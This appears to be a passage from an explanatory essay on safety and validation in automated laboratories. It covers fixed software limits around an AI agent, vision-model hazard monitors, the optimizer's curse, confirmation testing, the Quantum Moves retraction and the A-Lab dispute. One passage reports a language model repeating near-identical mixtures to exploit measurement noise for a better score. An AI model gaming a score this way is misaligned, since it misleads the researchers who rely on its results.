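The Beijing quantum processor is an example of how these layers can work in daily use. Guo and colleagues gave a language-model agent written procedures for maintaining the apparatus, and a person reviewed every change to those procedures. Within those procedures, the agent could choose which calibration to run, judge whether the result was good enough, and then accept it, repeat the calibration or look for a fault. It could also move the mirrors that aim the lasers and propose new settings for the next round.

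Ordinary software carried out these decisions. For each calibration, a fixed program selected an approved sequence of laser pulses and kept the scan within the range given in the written procedure. The program that controls the mirrors capped each step at 2 volts, whatever the agent requested, and the system then read back the position. The agent ran on a separate computer and reached the equipment through these programs.

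The mirror cap is the only numerical equipment limit the team gives, though they say fixed checks also enforce the safety boundaries for high-power lasers. Like the Canberra leash, the cap limits each step but not the total movement. A laboratory that needs to keep a strong beam away from something should also limit the mirror's final position or put a metal block in the beam's path.

The agent had to stop and ask when a required check failed or when an action was outside its authority. In one case, it checked the laser frequencies before an experiment and found the cooling laser 107 megahertz off its target. The written procedure treats anything beyond 30 megahertz as abnormal. Without being told to, the agent took a second reading seven seconds later, which showed the laser 565 megahertz off, while the other five had barely changed. Somebody had been adjusting the laser by hand, but the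 agent couldn't tell that was the cause, so it asked.

That was good judgement, and it probably saved some measurements, because a laser at the wrong frequency invalidates every later result. But the agent itself compared the readings and decided to stop. A different model, or the same one on another day, might have carried on because it thought the laser was settling down. The mirror cap doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If a mistake could injure someone, a fixed program or a circuit should trigger the stop.

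The team acknowledges that the deployment was not a controlled comparison. Nobody ran the apparatus for another 90 days with human operators, or simulated it without the limits. The published verdicts cover whether calibrations succeeded, not how often a limit blocked the agent. More than 850 tasks in 90 days show that an agent can do a lot of routine work within such limits, but they don't measure how much safety the limits added.

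### Cameras and AI judgement as an extra alarm

Other systems use AI to look for danger. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses cameras and a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, in a Liverpool laboratory with three mobile robots. The system looks for people without lab coats, people who may have collapsed, and unusually hot spots, then warns staff and tries to move the robots out of the way. It scored 88 per cent for spotting hazards and 95 per cent for its decisions. The 2025 preprint reported 97 per cent for spotting hazards. The later version added harder pictures, with several people and partly hidden bodies, which probably explains the drop.

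The tests replayed recordings from the laboratory in simulation. The 95 per cent figure for decisions also needs some care. When the model had to choose safe positions for the robots during a simulated fire, it succeeded in only one to six of every ten attempts. When it was given a list of positions outside the danger zones, it succeeded in eight to ten, so the good result depends on someone having removed the dangerous positions first. The team says these models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions by themselves.

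An 88 per cent success rate is also too low for a last barrier. If the other 12 per cent were all missed hazards, the system would fail about one time in eight, and even SIL 1 allows no more than one in ten. The system could still be useful as an additional alarm. If an interlock fails one time in 200, and an independent alarm catches 88 per cent of those cases early enough for someone to act, the combined failure rate drops to about one in 1,700.

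The alarm may come too late, though, because the vision model took several seconds to analyse a picture, and a solvent fire can spread in that time. False alarms are another problem. In the harder test, the better model for spotting collapsed people wrongly flagged 17 per cent of pictures of people who were fine. At one picture a minute, that is about ten false alarms an hour, and people would soon ignore them.

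Broader tests of safety judgement give similar results. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) showed models pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and asked them to identify hazards and plan what to do. The 164 tasks included some that the robot should refuse. GPT-5.2 had the best overall safety score among the models, 53.7, compared with 87.3 for trained people. In the riskier situations, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the danger correctly 77.1 per cent of the time and underestimated it in the rest, while people judged it correctly 94.5 per cent of the time.

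Newer models have since replaced both and may well do better, but exam-style questions are likely to remain a poor guide to this kind of judgement. OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score, 78.5 per cent, but judged the danger correctly in only 54.3 per cent of the riskier situations. Sun and colleagues also found that models tended to overlook transparent glassware, a weakness that matters in a chemistry laboratory. *LabRobFail* (2026) tests whether models can recognize 11 types of robot failure, rate their severity and suggest a correction.

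A monitor does better when it can compare the video with the procedure. *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception for Laboratory Safety* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) gave a video model the safety requirements for each step of a molecular biology protocol. The model's "missing rate" fell from 65 to 33.75 per cent. Such requirements may not exist for the unfamiliar steps of a discovered procedure.

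### The accident record

Deciding how much protection is enough would be easier if laboratories published their accidents. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) warns of possible accidents, from near misses to catastrophic failures, but dated reports of real ones are hard to find. *Safe-SDL* lists several kinds of incident: reactions that overwhelmed their cooling under AI-recommended conditions, robot collisions, mix-ups that combined incompatible materials, and biology experiments that breached containment. It doesn't say when, where or how often they happened, or whether anyone was hurt. The Argonne robot that picked up a whole plate, reported in a paper about solvents, is a more typical published mishap.

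The lack of accident reports isn't evidence that automated laboratories are safe, because there are still few such laboratories and they have little reason to publicize accidents. An international reporting system like the one in aviation, which the framework proposes, would help.

Factories have a longer record of robot accidents, although their robots are often much heavier. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a search of US workplace records since 1984 that found 43 robot accidents, all of which caused injuries and 29 of which were fatal. Minor accidents are probably missing, so this doesn't mean that most robot accidents are fatal. The paper also cites a study of 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. In most of the 25, the robot moved unexpectedly while a worker was within its reach, and many happened while people were dealing with a fault.

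Automated laboratories have the same problem when something jams. At the larger A-Lab, a student may try to clear a jam remotely, which keeps the student away from the robot, but a student at home may not know that a colleague has gone in to fix it. In factories, whoever enters the cage locks the power off and keeps the key. A laboratory can do the same, so that neither the optimizer nor the student at home can start the robot.

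## Testing whether the improvement is real

A procedure can pass every safety check and still be no better than the one it replaces. Its high score is weak evidence of improvement, even when the score measures the right thing, because the search selected the procedure for scoring high.

### Why the best score is too good

Suppose that 100 settings are all equally good, and that repeated runs of any one of them vary with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The software runs each setting once and reports the best. On average, that reading will be about 12.5 per cent above the true value, although there was nothing to find. With 500 settings it will be about 15 per cent above. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected excess is

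κₙ · σ

where κₙ is the average of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Settings, each run once | κₙ | Excess of the best reading with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 10% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5% |
| 500 | 3.04 | 15% |

James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let k be the setting with the best reading and m the setting that is truly best. The reading for k is at least as high as the reading for m, and the true value of k is no higher than that of m. So the error for k, meaning its reading minus its true value, is at least as large as the error for m. The average error for m is zero, so the average error for k can't be negative.

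Despite the curse, the software's choice of the highest reading is still sensible if all the readings are equally noisy. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the mistake is to believe the winner's score.

Real differences between settings make the excess smaller. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, it falls from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.54. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of an error in its simulation. Their 2007 correction shows that the curse fades more slowly than they first thought.

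In larger searches, noise inflates the winning score by the same formula as the proxy gap. The false share of the winner's lead is the noise's share of the variance in the measured scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) also gives the average size of that lead, κₙ times the spread of the scores. If the true values and the noise both have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the spread is 7.1 per cent and half the lead is false. The best of 100 settings then looks 17.7 per cent better than average but is really 8.9 per cent better. Late in a laboratory search, most trials are close to a good setting and have similar true values, so noise accounts for more of the differences in their scores.

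A lucky measurement can also misdirect a search that keeps moving to its best result so far, as the Canberra leash and the SuperKEKB box do. Suppose a change makes a procedure 5 per cent worse, the noise is 5 per cent, and the team knows the old value exactly. The change still has about a one-in-six chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, it looks 2.6 per cent better on average, and the search continues from the worse procedure.

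Some software tries to improve its score by exploiting measurement noise. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that mixes food colouring to match a target's absorption of light. In three campaigns, the language model Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures. Once it had concluded that the remaining error was noise, it repeated nearly identical mixtures to get a better score from a favourable reading. In one campaign it ran simulations to work out how best to do this, but the error didn't fall any further. Repeating a good mixture is reasonable if the objective is the best single reading, but it doesn't improve the mixture.

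### The confirmation test

The remedy is a new experiment that compares the discovered procedure with the old one, and the order of the steps matters.

The team starts by choosing one procedure and freezing it. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends the setting with the best average predicted by the model, because the best single reading is probably partly due to chance. The team then saves the settings, the control software and the analysis code, and changes none of them until the test is over. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the team freezes the network's weights.

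Next, the team writes down what will count as success, including the smallest gain worth having, the number of runs, the score for a failed run and the faults that justify discarding a run. Without such a rule, the team can easily stop after a lucky run or find a reason to discard the worst one. The rule should also cover what happens if the procedure fails, because testing more procedures gives useless ones more chances to pass. A useless procedure has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a two-sided 5 per cent test in the favourable direction. If a team tests ten useless procedures, the chance that at least one passes is 22 per cent.

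The new runs begin only then, and no reading from the search counts towards the result, because noise may have inflated it. *Numerical Optimization Strategies for the Variational Hamiltonian Ansatz in Noisy Quantum Environments* (2025) re-evaluated the solutions that several optimizers had found for a simulated quantum problem and concluded that noise had "created the illusion of superior performance". Many of GPT-5's DNA-joining reactions also showed smaller gains when scientists retested them.

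Retesting several finalists and reporting the best result causes a milder form of the winner's curse. With eight equally good finalists, six runs each and 5 per cent noise per run, the winner's average would still be about 3 per cent too high. The winner therefore needs one more set of runs by itself.

The old procedure has to run in the same session, alternating with the new one. Suppose the apparatus is warming up and every run scores 0.5 per cent better than the run before. Six runs of the old procedure followed by six of the new one would show a false gain of 3 per cent. Simple alternation cuts this to 0.5 per cent. The order old, new, new, old, repeated three times, removes it if the drift is steady. Drift is rarely that steady, so many experimenters randomize the order within each pair. They also have to reset the equipment between runs so that residue from one procedure doesn't affect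 the other.

If a person judges any part of the result, someone else should replace the names of the procedures with codes. A biologist counting colonies may count more generously on the plate they expect to do better. Automatic scoring avoids this problem, but people often still decide which images are too blurred to use. They should do this without knowing which procedure produced each image.

Finally, the team measures the result using a method that played no part in the optimizer's score. The food-colouring robot shows why. Its score used the absorption at only three wavelengths. For one target, the Bayesian optimizer and the language model both matched all three to within the instrument's accuracy, but their mixtures were visibly different colours, so at least one must have differed from the target in a way the score did not measure. More runs with the same three filters would not have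 revealed the difference.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the noise and on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. For two procedures with equally noisy results, the usual approximation is

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

where n is the number of runs of each procedure, σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and δ is the difference. For a two-sided 5 per cent test, z₁ is 1.96. For 90 per cent power, which means a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, z₂ is 1.28. With 5 per cent noise and a 10 per cent difference,

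n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (5/10)² ≈ 5.3

so the team needs about six runs of each procedure. The formula assumes that σ is already known. If the team has to estimate it from the same 12 runs, the power is closer to 88 per cent, and a seventh run of each raises it to about 93.

Smaller gains take many more runs to confirm. A 5 per cent difference needs about 21 runs of each procedure, and a 2 per cent difference about 130. In a cold-atom experiment with a ten-second cycle, the 260 runs needed to test for a 2 per cent difference take about 45 minutes. If each run means growing a film or testing a battery, the team may have to accept that it can't tell a 2 per cent gain from none.

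A new procedure can pass the test while the size of its gain remains uncertain. If six runs of each procedure show a difference of 10 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 4 to 16 per cent. That is enough to show that the new procedure is better, but the true gain could be well above or below 10 per cent.

Each repeat has to be a complete run. Photographing one cloud of atoms six times, or measuring one batch of catalyst six times, shows how noisy the instrument is but not how much the next cloud or batch will differ.

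Twelve confirmation runs give a better answer than repeating every setting during the search. Running each of 100 settings five times takes 400 extra runs and still leaves the best average up to 5.6 per cent too high.

When even 12 runs are impractical, statistics can correct some of the bias. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the usual error bars are invalid for a winner chosen from the data, and they offer a correction that adapts to the amount of selection bias. Smith and Winkler proposed combining each estimate with a prior expectation of how good the options are likely to be, which pulls extreme scores back towards the average. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where those priors should come from, which is a difficulty for an unfamiliar procedure. Neither method can detect whether a score measures the wrong thing.

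### Giving the old procedure a fair chance

A confirmation test is unfair if the old procedure is badly tuned. Almost any new procedure will beat it, and extra runs only make the unfair result look more certain.

The old procedure should get the same treatment as the new one. If the apparatus has drifted since someone last adjusted it, that person should readjust it. Both procedures need the same time limit, equipment and measurement. If the team also claims that its software searches better than people do, people should get as many trials as the software and be free to change the same settings.

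Whether human experts or an algorithm performs better can depend on the number of trials. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a comparison on a simple model of a chemical synthesis in which temperature was the only setting. Human experts had a 15 per cent higher yield over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, Bayesian optimization was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best temperature, which none of the experts did. The review also lists speed-ups from 2.5-fold to 56-fold in different studies, but each number depends on what the researchers chose as the comparison.

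### Quantum Moves

The best-documented unfair comparison in this field made algorithms look worse than people. *Exploring the Quantum Speed Limit with Computer Games*, a 2015 preprint by Sørensen and colleagues that *Nature* published in 2016, described a game called Quantum Moves. The game simulates a quantum computing task in which the player uses an optical tweezer, a focused laser beam, to take an atom from another tweezer and carry it to a target. On screen, the atom looks like a liquid that sloshes if the player moves too fast.

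A solution sets the position and strength of the movable tweezer at every moment. Its score is the fidelity, which measures how closely the atom's final quantum state matches the desired one:

F = |⟨φ|U|ψ⟩|²

Here ψ is the starting state, U is the effect of the tweezer's movements and φ is the target state. A perfect transfer scores 1. The aim was to reach 0.999 in the shortest possible time.

The group at Aarhus University in Denmark compared the players with its own algorithm, KASS, a version of an established technique called the Krotov method. KASS did badly, and the group concluded in its paper that "players succeed where purely numerical optimization fails". The result got a lot of attention. In Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*, a physicist who wasn't involved called it "really mind-blowing".

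The paper's evidence against the algorithm came from 2,400 runs of six hours each, or 600 days of computing. Every run used the same code, so more runs could not reveal an error in it.

Dries Sels, a physicist then at Harvard, was the first to challenge the result. In *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (2017), he beat all the players with a very simple method called stochastic ascent. The method divides the movement into steps, such as 40, and gives each a random value. It then goes through the steps in random order, tries every allowed value for one step while holding the others fixed, and keeps the best. It stops when no single change helps.

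Allan Grønlund, a computer scientist at Aarhus, repeated the work and confirmed Sels's result in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019). He also tried two more standard algorithms, including a basic Krotov method, and both beat the players. This made the failure of KASS very puzzling, since it was also a Krotov method.

Grønlund asked for the code in July 2019. According to Aarhus University's *How management dealt with the Nature article case*, the head of the physics department eventually ordered the group to hand it over, which it did on 1 December. Grønlund had found the error by 13 December.

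In *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, Grønlund (2020) reports that the code reproduced the published result, so the problem was in the code itself. Grønlund then plotted KASS's solutions and saw that the strength of the movable tweezer, which had to carry the atom, kept falling towards zero. The other algorithms turned it up to full power. Grønlund next let KASS change only the strength, starting from good positions. The fidelity fell, but it rose when Grønlund reversed the direction of the changes.

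That led to the formula that told KASS which way to adjust the strength. In the code's units, the tweezer's effect at position x is

f = A · exp[−32 (x − p)²]

where A is its strength and p is the position of its centre. The derivative of f with respect to A is exp[−32 (x − p)²]. The code had a minus sign in front of it, so KASS searched for the worst strength instead of the best. When Grønlund corrected that one sign and ran the code from 50 of the original random starting points, it outperformed every player.

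The comparison had a second problem. The group also refined the players' solutions with an algorithm, but used a different version that could hardly change the tweezer's strength. The players' solutions therefore kept the high strengths that the players had chosen, while the faulty code lowered the strengths in the computer's solutions. The version used on the players' solutions also ran for 25 per cent more iterations at each stage.

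Because of the error, the paper was also wrong about what players had learned. It attributed two strategies to them, one that stops short of the atom and one that moves past it. Grønlund plotted the players' original movements and found only the first. The second came from the algorithm, which could not raise the strength of weak solutions and changed their positions instead.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at the authors' request. Ulrik Uggerhøj, the head of the physics department, had already told staff in *Translation of yesterday's e-mail* that the claim that players succeed where algorithms fail was incorrect. The university's Research Practice Committee judged the delay in sharing the code to be questionable research practice.

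ScienceAtHome, the group behind the game, wrote in *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper* that it had compared the players with a "severely handicapped algorithm". It described the corrected algorithm as "roughly on par" with the combined human and computer results, a milder verdict than Grønlund's. The group also regretted not running small numerical tests that would have exposed the error. A plot of the tweezer's strength would have been enough. When a standard method does surprisingly badly, its output is worth checking at least as closely as the winning method's.

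The group rewrote its code for a second version of the game, which Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020) tested on three problems in *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*. Players with an optimizer built into the game did about as well as the best standard methods. Refining players' attempts on a computer cluster was the only method that came close to the best results on all three problems. So people may have something to contribute, but much less than the first paper claimed.

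### Comparing optimizers

Laboratories need the same care when they compare optimizers. *RECOB* (Xie, Wan and Chen, 2026) compared ten optimizers on 14 tasks from chemistry and materials science. Models trained on data from real experiments supplied the result for any setting an optimizer tried. Each optimizer had 20 trials per task. The optimizers all started from the same ten settings, and each then chose 100 more.

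HEBO, a form of Bayesian optimization, had the best average rank, and random search had the worst. On average, HEBO's best result fell short of the best known by 6 per cent of the range of scores, compared with 20 per cent for random search. But HEBO's lead over the next two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.084 for each). When the team replaced the models with the original measurements, so that each proposal returned the nearest unused experiment, HEBO dropped to sixth place after 60 trials. The bottom three methods stayed the same. One of them, Gryffin, is also a form of Bayesian optimization, so choosing a Bayesian method doesn't guarantee a good search.

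The benchmark is therefore good evidence that most methods that learn from their results beat random search, but weak evidence about which of the good ones is best. It also leaves out experimental noise, because Xie and colleagues found no single noise model that would suit every task. *Bayesian Optimization for Intrinsically Noisy Response Surfaces* (van Beek, 2025) warns that researchers don't fully understand how the usual simplifying assumptions affect Bayesian optimization in noisy experiments.

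Noise can change which method is preferable. *Numerical Optimization Strategies for the Variational Hamiltonian Ansatz in Noisy Quantum Environments* found that, in the simulated quantum problem, some methods that were fast without noise did poorly with it, while SPSA, a slower method, tolerated it. The type of problem matters too. CMA-ES came sixth in RECOB's main ranking, but *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms for Automated Calibration of Quantum Devices* (2025) found that it did best at tuning control pulses, while the other methods tended to stall on one of the pulses.

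Tests on real equipment include the noise but usually have few repeats. In the food-colouring experiment, each method had one campaign of 48 mixtures per target. The language model matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 for the first two and never matched the third. The language model repeated mixtures mostly after it had matched the target, so the repeats don't explain its speed.

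The language model's starting points might explain its better results. The Bayesian optimizer had to begin with 12 random mixtures, while the language model chose its own, beginning with an equal mix and then each liquid alone. The language model had matched two of the targets before the Bayesian optimizer could choose any mixtures. Also, if the methods were equally good, one or the other would still win all three targets a quarter of the time. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more confident conclusion may need further experiments. A fairer test would run several campaigns per target, with both methods starting from the same mixtures. This would be practical, at about four hours per campaign and roughly $7 for the language model.

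## When the automated analysis is wrong

Repeating an experiment won't reveal an error that the automated analysis makes every time. The best-documented case is the A-Lab in Berkeley. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. A correction in January 2026 lowered the count to 36 out of 57 and explained that "new" did not necessarily mean new to science. Outside chemists who re-analysed the data accept only three of the compounds, and say that none of those was new.

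### How the A-Lab chose its recipes

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated materials. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) looked for compounds that should be stable in air and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of known crystals. For each target, software trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes, each with starting powders and a temperature.

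The first recipe for the target MgNi(PO₃)₄ used the most common sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus. For the second, the software found a similar known material, a barium magnesium phosphate, and copied its starting powders, replacing the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. Another model predicted a temperature for each recipe. The laboratory used the average, 900 °C, so that all five could share a furnace.

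Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan. If no recipe produced more than 50 per cent of the target, a planning algorithm chose new ones. It assumes that solids react two at a time, records what each pair forms, and avoids products that would release little energy by reacting further. With the first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, the reaction stalled after forming two phosphates that could release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom by reacting further. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, which could release 77 thousandths, and the yield reached 75 per cent.

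### How software identified the product

A crystal is made of repeating layers of atoms, and X-rays reflect strongly from them only at certain angles. Those angles follow Bragg's law,

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the X-ray wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The scan is a graph of peaks, with 2θ along the bottom. Their positions give the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. A mixture of compounds gives all their patterns on top of one another.

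Chemists usually interpret such a scan by Rietveld refinement. They choose the crystal structures they think are present, calculate the combined pattern, and adjust the amounts, layer distances and peak widths until it matches the measurement. A common measure of the mismatch is

R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ yᵢ² ]

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at the i-th angle, cᵢ is the calculated one, and wᵢ gives more weight to the more precise readings. A low value means that the chosen structures can reproduce the pattern, but some other set of structures might do so equally well.

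The A-Lab automated this in two steps. First, a neural network predicted which compounds were in the powder. The team trained a separate version for each target, using simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds with the same elements. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning to lower R_wp, then carried out the refinement and estimated how much of each compound was present. Szymanski and colleagues trained this program on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other powders. It got the proportions about right, but these mixtures were much easier to analyze than an unfamiliar product containing five elements.

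If the target made up more than half of the product, the software recorded a success and stopped working on that target.

### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected publicly soon after the paper appeared. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also wrote to *Nature* with examples in which the calculated patterns differed dramatically from the measured ones. Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, joined him for a full re-analysis, which Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, so they don't claim their fits are definitive.

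They examined 43 compounds. The A-Lab team had classed 36 as successes, including two that people had finished by hand, and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product. The headline count of 41 left out the two finished by hand but included the seven partial successes, which fell below the laboratory's own 50 per cent threshold.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 claimed successes:

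| Error | Number of the 36 affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits so badly that it proves nothing | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| A known disordered version exists, and nothing shows that the sample was ordered | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| Other researchers had already reported the compound | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The only compound without an error in their table was CaFe₂P₂O₉, whose recipe the planning algorithm had improved. Even that compound was not new when the paper appeared, because other researchers had described it as a natural mineral in 2023.

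The most common error is mistaking a known disordered material for a new ordered one. Many crystals are disordered, meaning that two kinds of atom share the same set of sites at random. Standard calculations can't easily represent a site that is half magnesium and half nickel, so the Materials Project gives every atom a definite place. The resulting ordered structure may be missing from the catalogue of known crystals even though chemists have made the disordered version for decades. On this basis, critics estimate that 24 of the 36 claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

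Mg₃NiO₄ shows how an X-ray pattern can distinguish the two. In the predicted structure, layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers that contain only magnesium. The pattern repeats every 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the usual copper X-ray source has a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms. Bragg's law then gives

sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.203) ≈ 0.183

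so there should be a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. If the metals are mixed at random, every layer is on average a quarter nickel. Reflections from neighbouring layers then cancel exactly, and the peak disappears. The measured pattern has no such peak.

The critics also estimated the composition from the size of the repeating unit, which is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. If it shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, the share of nickel is

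(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

which is close to the quarter that the formula requires. So the sample probably had the right ingredients in a random arrangement, as in a series of magnesium-nickel oxides that chemists have studied for many years. The A-Lab team's own structure file for this compound was disordered too.

People were partly responsible for this error. The software had failed to make Mg₃NiO₄, and the claimed success came after people reground and reheated the sample. The A-Lab's automatic list of reactions even includes magnesium oxide and nickel oxide combining to form MgNiO₂, a known disordered compound whose diffraction pattern closely matches the final sample's.

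In other cases, X-rays can hardly distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one. The two versions of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have almost identical patterns because tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51. The critics could fit the pattern from the A-Lab's sample with a known disordered compound and some tin oxide. They point out that this compound is related to Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

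"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. According to the paper, the lab had correctly made at most three of its 58 targets, and other researchers had already reported those three.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do afterwards. That is a fair defence of imperfect fits, but it doesn't answer the objection that the compounds were already known.

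*Nature* published the correction on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the paper. *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) says that the paper's claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation" and were meant to refer to materials new to the prediction platform. The correction also changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

The team also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. That left 40 reported successes. After refitting the patterns by hand, the team upheld 36 of them and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this re-analysis.

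The 36 upheld compounds differ from the 36 in the critics' table, which includes the two that people finished by hand and the one that the correction removed. At most 33 compounds are therefore on both lists. The upheld 36 also include at least three of the seven partial successes, since only four of the 40 dropped out.

The two sides also define success differently. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if the product contains the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form, even with prominent by-products. Leeman and colleagues reject this definition because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. I think the broader definition is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a given composition, but not for claiming to have discovered a material.

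The corrected supplement contains perhaps the most revealing evidence. For each target, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or a closely related material:

| Earlier report found? | Targets | Made or inconclusive, including the two finished by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 44 | 38 |
| No | 13 | 4 |

The A-Lab therefore did much better with familiar chemistry. Some of the targets without earlier reports may be impossible to make, so the table doesn't measure how good the robots are. But it suggests the original success rate was a poor guide to how often the laboratory would make something truly new.

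The A-Lab team has conceded that its wording on novelty was open to misreading, that people can do better refinements, and that four identifications are uncertain. The critics have always accepted that the robotics is impressive, that software can suggest sensible recipes, and that other recipes might produce the predicted ordered compounds. The two sides still disagree about whether a disordered product counts as the target, and whether the X-ray patterns are good enough to identify most of the other products. The critics' paper came out before the manual re-analysis, so it doesn't cover it.

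### When one program both steers and certifies

The A-Lab used the same analysis to decide what to try next and whether it had succeeded. If the analysis missed a target that was there, the laboratory would keep trying and might correct the mistake. But if it found a target that wasn't there, the laboratory would stop and count the mistake as a success.

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes for 57 targets, or about six for each. Suppose the program wrongly passes 5 per cent of failed recipes, and its mistakes are independent. A target that nobody can make then has a chance of

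1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

of passing at least once in six attempts. This is another form of the selection bias that inflates an optimizer's best score. The real risk could be higher or lower, because a program that misreads one sample will probably misread similar ones too.

The loop may have stopped too soon on Ba₂ZrSnO₆. The critics fitted the sample's pattern with four known materials, including two of the starting powders, and the disordered version of the target made up only 21 per cent of their fitted mixture. If the critics are right, the sample failed the 50 per cent test even by the broader definition, and the loop should have kept looking for a better recipe.

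Mistakes can also spread to later experiments. The planning algorithm used its record of 88 reactions to predict the results of recipes and skip those that seemed redundant, which could shrink a search by up to 80 per cent. One entry records a reaction between a barium tin oxide and zirconium oxide that forms Ba₂ZrSnO₆. If that product was misidentified, the algorithm could skip a good recipe in a later search.

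The automated refinement was supposed to confirm the neural network's answer, but both programs used the same scan, so it was a weaker check than an independent measurement. A second program can't distinguish tin from antimony if the scan itself doesn't separate them.

### Checks that would have caught the errors

The most useful check is to try to explain the pattern without the target. The team, or its software, lists every known material that could form from the ingredients, along with leftover starting powders, contaminants and disordered versions of the target, and fits those first. Adding the target must then account for something that the known materials can't, preferably a peak that the team named in advance.

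Choosing that peak beforehand also shows whether the experiment can detect it. The ordered version of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ should have a peak at 9.3° that the known disordered version lacks, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°, so no analysis program could have found it in the data.

A lower R_wp isn't enough reason to prefer the target over known materials. A less symmetrical structure gives the software more values to adjust, so the structure can fit better even if it is wrong. A small missing peak may also change R_wp less than a slight error in the shape of the large peaks. Leeman and colleagues recommend choosing the simpler, more symmetrical structure when both fit about equally well.

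The next check is to use another method to find which elements are present. The predicted pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of the known compound Ni₂(PO₃)₄, so a good fit doesn't show that any calcium entered the crystal. Energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies elements from the X-rays they emit, could help. The A-Lab team used it to investigate a failed target, CaCr₂P₂O₉, and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms for every metal atom instead of the expected 0.66, because much of the phosphate had evaporated.

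This method works best on a pure sample or on individual grains, because a mixture's average composition can look right even if the target is absent. It also can't tell an ordered compound from a disordered one with the same composition. For that, chemists need another technique, such as neutron diffraction. Researchers have used it to study how nickel shares sites with zinc or cobalt in similar phosphates, since X-rays barely distinguish those metals.

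The software should also be able to return "undecided". That would have been the right result for whether the atoms in Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ were ordered. The A-Lab's neural network already produced a confidence score, the share of 100 slightly different versions of the network that agreed. But a high score wouldn't help if all of them failed to identify the same alternative. It would be better to return "undecided" whenever known materials fit the data about as well as the target. The laboratory should then send the sample for another measurement and leave it out of the success count.

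Finally, experts should re-analyse a random sample of the results. If 24 of 36 claimed successes are doubtful, the chance that three chosen at random are all sound is

(12 × 11 × 10) / (36 × 35 × 34) ≈ 0.03

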